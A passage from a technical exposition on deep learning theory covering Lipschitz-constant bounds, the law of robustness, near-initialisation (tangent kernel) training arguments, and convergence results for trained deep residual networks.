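The key lemma bounds each α_j by the Lipschitz constant of f. Pick a point on the hyperplane of neuron j that lies on no other neuron's hyperplane. Near that point, every other neuron is either off or linear, so as we cross the hyperplane in the direction u_j, the slope of f jumps by exactly α_j. Both slopes lie between −K and K, hence |α_j| ≤ 2K. The original weights can be as large as we like, but a K-Lipschitz function has a representation with bounded ones. The logarithm of the net's size is then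 of order d·n_1 times a logarithm, and the rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke. For Gaussian inputs, or inputs uniform on the sphere with d ≥ 3, the result is

K ≥ cε √(N / (n_1 log(Cn_1Nd/ε))).

The logarithm is no worse than the one in the theorem for bounded weights, but the lemma is less general because it requires an activation with sharp kinks and only one hidden layer. With a smooth activation σ, the difference (σ(u·x + η) − σ(u·x))/η stays bounded and Lipschitz as η shrinks, but its coefficients grow like 1/η. With a second hidden layer, the theorem cannot hold for every activation, since the network with one enormous weight is a counterexample. That network uses a very complicated activation, and Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether a similar counterexample exists for ReLU networks.

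Shmalo also trained networks on 192 random labels with d = 24, using a penalty that favours small Lipschitz constants. With 24, 96 and 384 neurons, the measured Lipschitz constants were 5.5, 4.9 and 4.7, while √(N/n_1) was 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7. These constants are consistent with the law but decrease very little with the extra width. An explicit network with 2N neurons has a Lipschitz constant below 5 when the inputs are nearly perpendicular, which matches the law at that width up to the logarithm. It is an open question whether two-layer networks can reach √(N/n_1) with far fewer than N neurons.

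### Weights that stay near their initial values

A net has to cover every network in the class. If training moves the weights only a short distance, we can instead prove a property at initialisation and show that it still holds after any small change to the weights. The property then holds for every weight vector in a ball around the initial one, including the trained weights, even though they depend on the data.

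The distance Z_k(x) to the data mean is a good example. Suppose that the widths all equal the input dimension, n = d, with He initialisation and an input of length about √n, and that all operator norms are at most 4 before and after training. If the weights, rescaled to variance 1, move a total distance R, then f_k(x) moves by at most √(2k)·4^(k−1)·R, by the earlier estimate. The data mean moves by at most about the same amount, so Z_k(x) changes by at most about twice as much. For k = 2, R = 10 and a million neurons per layer, Z_2(x) is about 714 at initialisation and changes by at most about 160. Claim (b) therefore still holds after training at every training point, and the argument works for ReLU.

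It remains to show that R is small. Let J again be the matrix of gradients, and let e be the vector of the N training errors. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀe‖, and ‖e‖ decreases at the rate ‖Jᵀe‖²/‖e‖. As long as the tangent kernel JJᵀ has smallest eigenvalue at least λ_0, this rate is at least √λ_0 times the speed. Integrating over time gives

R ≤ ‖e(0)‖/√λ_0.

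The kernel has to stay well conditioned during training, and the perturbation argument is used to show that it does. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) states the lemma for networks whose layers all have width n, parametrised so that the kernel doesn't grow with n. In a ball of fixed radius around the initial weights, each gradient has length at most a constant a, and it changes between any two points by at most a(log n)^q/√n times the distance between them, where q depends on the architecture. Both bounds hold with high probability over the initial weights once n is large enough.

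Let s be the smallest singular value of J at initialisation, and consider the ball of radius 2‖e(0)‖/s around the initial weights. If J changes by less than s/2 inside this ball, its smallest singular value stays above s/2. The bound on R, with λ_0 = s²/4, then shows that the weights cannot leave the ball. Since J has N rows and ‖e(0)‖ is of order √N, this condition on J requires n to be at least of order N²/s⁴, up to logarithms. For N = 60,000 and s = 1, that is 3.6 billion neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

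The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) lists the assumptions behind this kind of argument: bounded data, an activation whose derivative is Lipschitz, and an infinite-width tangent kernel with eigenvalues bounded away from zero. Feature concentration can establish the eigenvalue bound. ReLU's derivative is not Lipschitz, so bounding R for ReLU needs a different proof.

Claim (a) for fresh inputs requires a bound on the Lipschitz constant after training. The product of the operator norms is still a bound, but it grows exponentially with depth. According to Dirksen and colleagues, Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026) extend width-independent bounds from networks at initialisation to networks that stay near their initial weights. These bounds also grow exponentially with depth, and they require smooth activations. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks for future work.

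Staying close to the initial weights also limits robustness. With inputs of length 1 and outputs of order 1, a random ReLU network of fixed depth has a Lipschitz constant of order √d. If training leaves this constant roughly unchanged, the law of robustness requires only about N parameters, and adding more doesn't make the network any smoother.

### Trained residual networks

Recent work on residual networks follows the weights even when training changes the features substantially. In these networks, each of L blocks adds a small correction to a hidden state with D coordinates, and the correction is an average over M neurons. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that after a fixed number of training steps the hidden state is close to that of an infinitely deep network. The error is of order

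1/L + √(D/(LM)),

with high probability over the initial weights.

In the infinite network, the hidden states follow a path that doesn't depend on any individual neuron. A neuron trained along that path has final weights that depend only on its own initial weights, so the neurons remain independent after training. Averaging over LM neurons gives errors of order 1/√(LM) in each direction. The proof then bounds the difference between the finite network's path and the infinite network's. This strategy doesn't require an ε-net or the assumption that the weights barely change during training.

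Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, prove a better rate for the outputs. For Gaussian initial weights, the error is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LM) + D/(LM),

up to a logarithm of the number of steps and the failure probability. The output depends on the hidden state mainly through a few directions, and the error in each direction is smaller than the error of the whole vector by a factor of about √D. The same difference between a vector and its projections separates claim (a) from claim (c). With L = 64 and M = D = 4096, and all constants set to 1, the bound is 0.14 for the hidden state and 0.03 for the output.

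*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) proves, for the hidden states, that letting D grow as well adds an error of order 1/√D. At D = 4096, 1/√D is about 0.016.

These theorems show that two networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights give nearly the same outputs, but they don't show that the features concentrate over inputs. Gibson and Reisinger also assume a convex loss, clipped gradients and an activation with three bounded derivatives, which again excludes ReLU. Their constant does not depend on L, M or D, but the number of training steps must stay fixed as the network grows, so the result doesn't cover networks trained until the error reaches zero.
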